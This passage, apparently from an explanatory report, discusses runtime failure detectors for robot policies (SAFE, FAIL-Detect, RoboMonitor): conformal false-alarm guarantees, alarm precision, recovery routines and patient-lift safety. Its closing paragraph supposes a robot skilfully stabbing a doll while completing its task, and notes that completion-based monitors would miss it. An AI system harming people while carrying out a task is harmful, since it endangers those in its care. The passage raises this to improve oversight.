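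False alarms did not always stay near 5%. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or used a green towel instead of a white or grey one, thresholds calibrated under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. The guarantee doesn't cover these cases because the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Recalibrating on successful runs from the changed setting helped, but those runs have to be collected first. Xu and colleagues also suggest that some of the flagged successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures.

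A generalist robot constantly encounters unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm triggered by anything unfamiliar would go off too often. *SAFE* (2025) instead describes a detector that uses the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, which look similar across tasks when the model fails. A small network learns to recognise this pattern from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

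On simulated tasks that the detector had never seen, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best older method and 50% for guessing. The detector's best version also separated failures from successes better than the older methods on a real arm, in tests with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. However, the detector's alarm threshold comes from successful runs on familiar tasks, so the conformal guarantee covers only new runs of those tasks. The false-alarm rate on a new task has to be measured.

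*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses only the camera images and the instruction, so it works with any policy. Ajith and colleagues first train it on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then on up to 100 recordings labelled with task stage, failures and completion. The monitor has no conformal threshold, which they name as future work. In 40 real trials of packing reels into a tote, it detected 15 of 18 failures and never started a recovery by mistake.

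If the trials were independent, the binomial bounds from the last section put the detection rate above 62% and the share of trials with a mistaken recovery below 7.2%, each with 95% confidence. A perfect record on false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than a conformal threshold calibrated at 5%, as long as conditions stay the same. Both stages of the monitor's training also included recordings of this task. On a harder set of recordings from four tasks, its average precision for failures was 72% after training on 100 labelled recordings and 46% after training on 52. Average precision here is the share of alarms that were right, averaged over possible thresholds.

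### False alarms and missed failures

FAIL-Detect and SAFE both calibrate on successful runs, so their guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that they detect any failures. With a 5% limit on false alarms, a monitor that sounded an alarm in a random 5% of runs would meet the same guarantee and miss 95% of failures.

*SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$". At $\alpha = 0.05$, this is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the robot is failing. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of lifts, and the monitor catches 80% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful lifts. In 1,000 lifts there are about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only about 14% of alarms are correct, and a nurse who learns this may respond to them less urgently.

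The rank argument can also guarantee detection if the alarm is calibrated on failures. The hospital would record the highest score that each of 19 failed lifts reached before any harm occurred, and set the alarm at the lowest of these 19 values. A new failure that is exchangeable with them stays below that level with probability at most 1/20, so on average the monitor detects at least 95% of such failures in time. This guarantee does not cover false alarms. If successes and failures have similar scores, no threshold can keep both error rates low, and only a better score will help. The hospital would also have to stage the 19 failures with a dummy, and real failures might look different.

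### From an alarm to a recovery

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. A later account of Sentinel in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes it as a way to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that forecasts the result of the robot's proposed actions, so that a warning can come before the robot carries them out.

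In the reel-packing trials, RoboMonitor's alarms started recovery routines that engineers had written in advance. These routines worked in 13 of 15 attempts. RoboMonitor missed three other failures, so the system detected and repaired 13 of 18 failures (72%). The robot didn't complete five trials, which matches the three missed failures plus the two unsuccessful recoveries.

A robot lifting a patient in a sling can't wait for help as it could after dropping a reel on the table, because stopping halfway may be as dangerous as carrying on. It needs a safe way to lower the patient from any height, and that procedure needs its own tests. RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds to process each set of images, during which a lift running at 100 mm per second moves the patient 20 mm, and the nurse takes far longer than that to reach the bed.

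These monitors also depend on how people label the runs, and those labels usually record whether the robot finished the task. A monitor calibrated on completed runs would probably raise no alarm while a robot skilfully stabbed the doll from the last section. To catch this, people would have to label runs by whether they approve of what the robot did. The rank argument works equally well with such labels, and 19 approved runs would be enough to limit false alarms to 5% on average. But the monitor would still need a score that can distinguish the runs people reject from the ones they approve.
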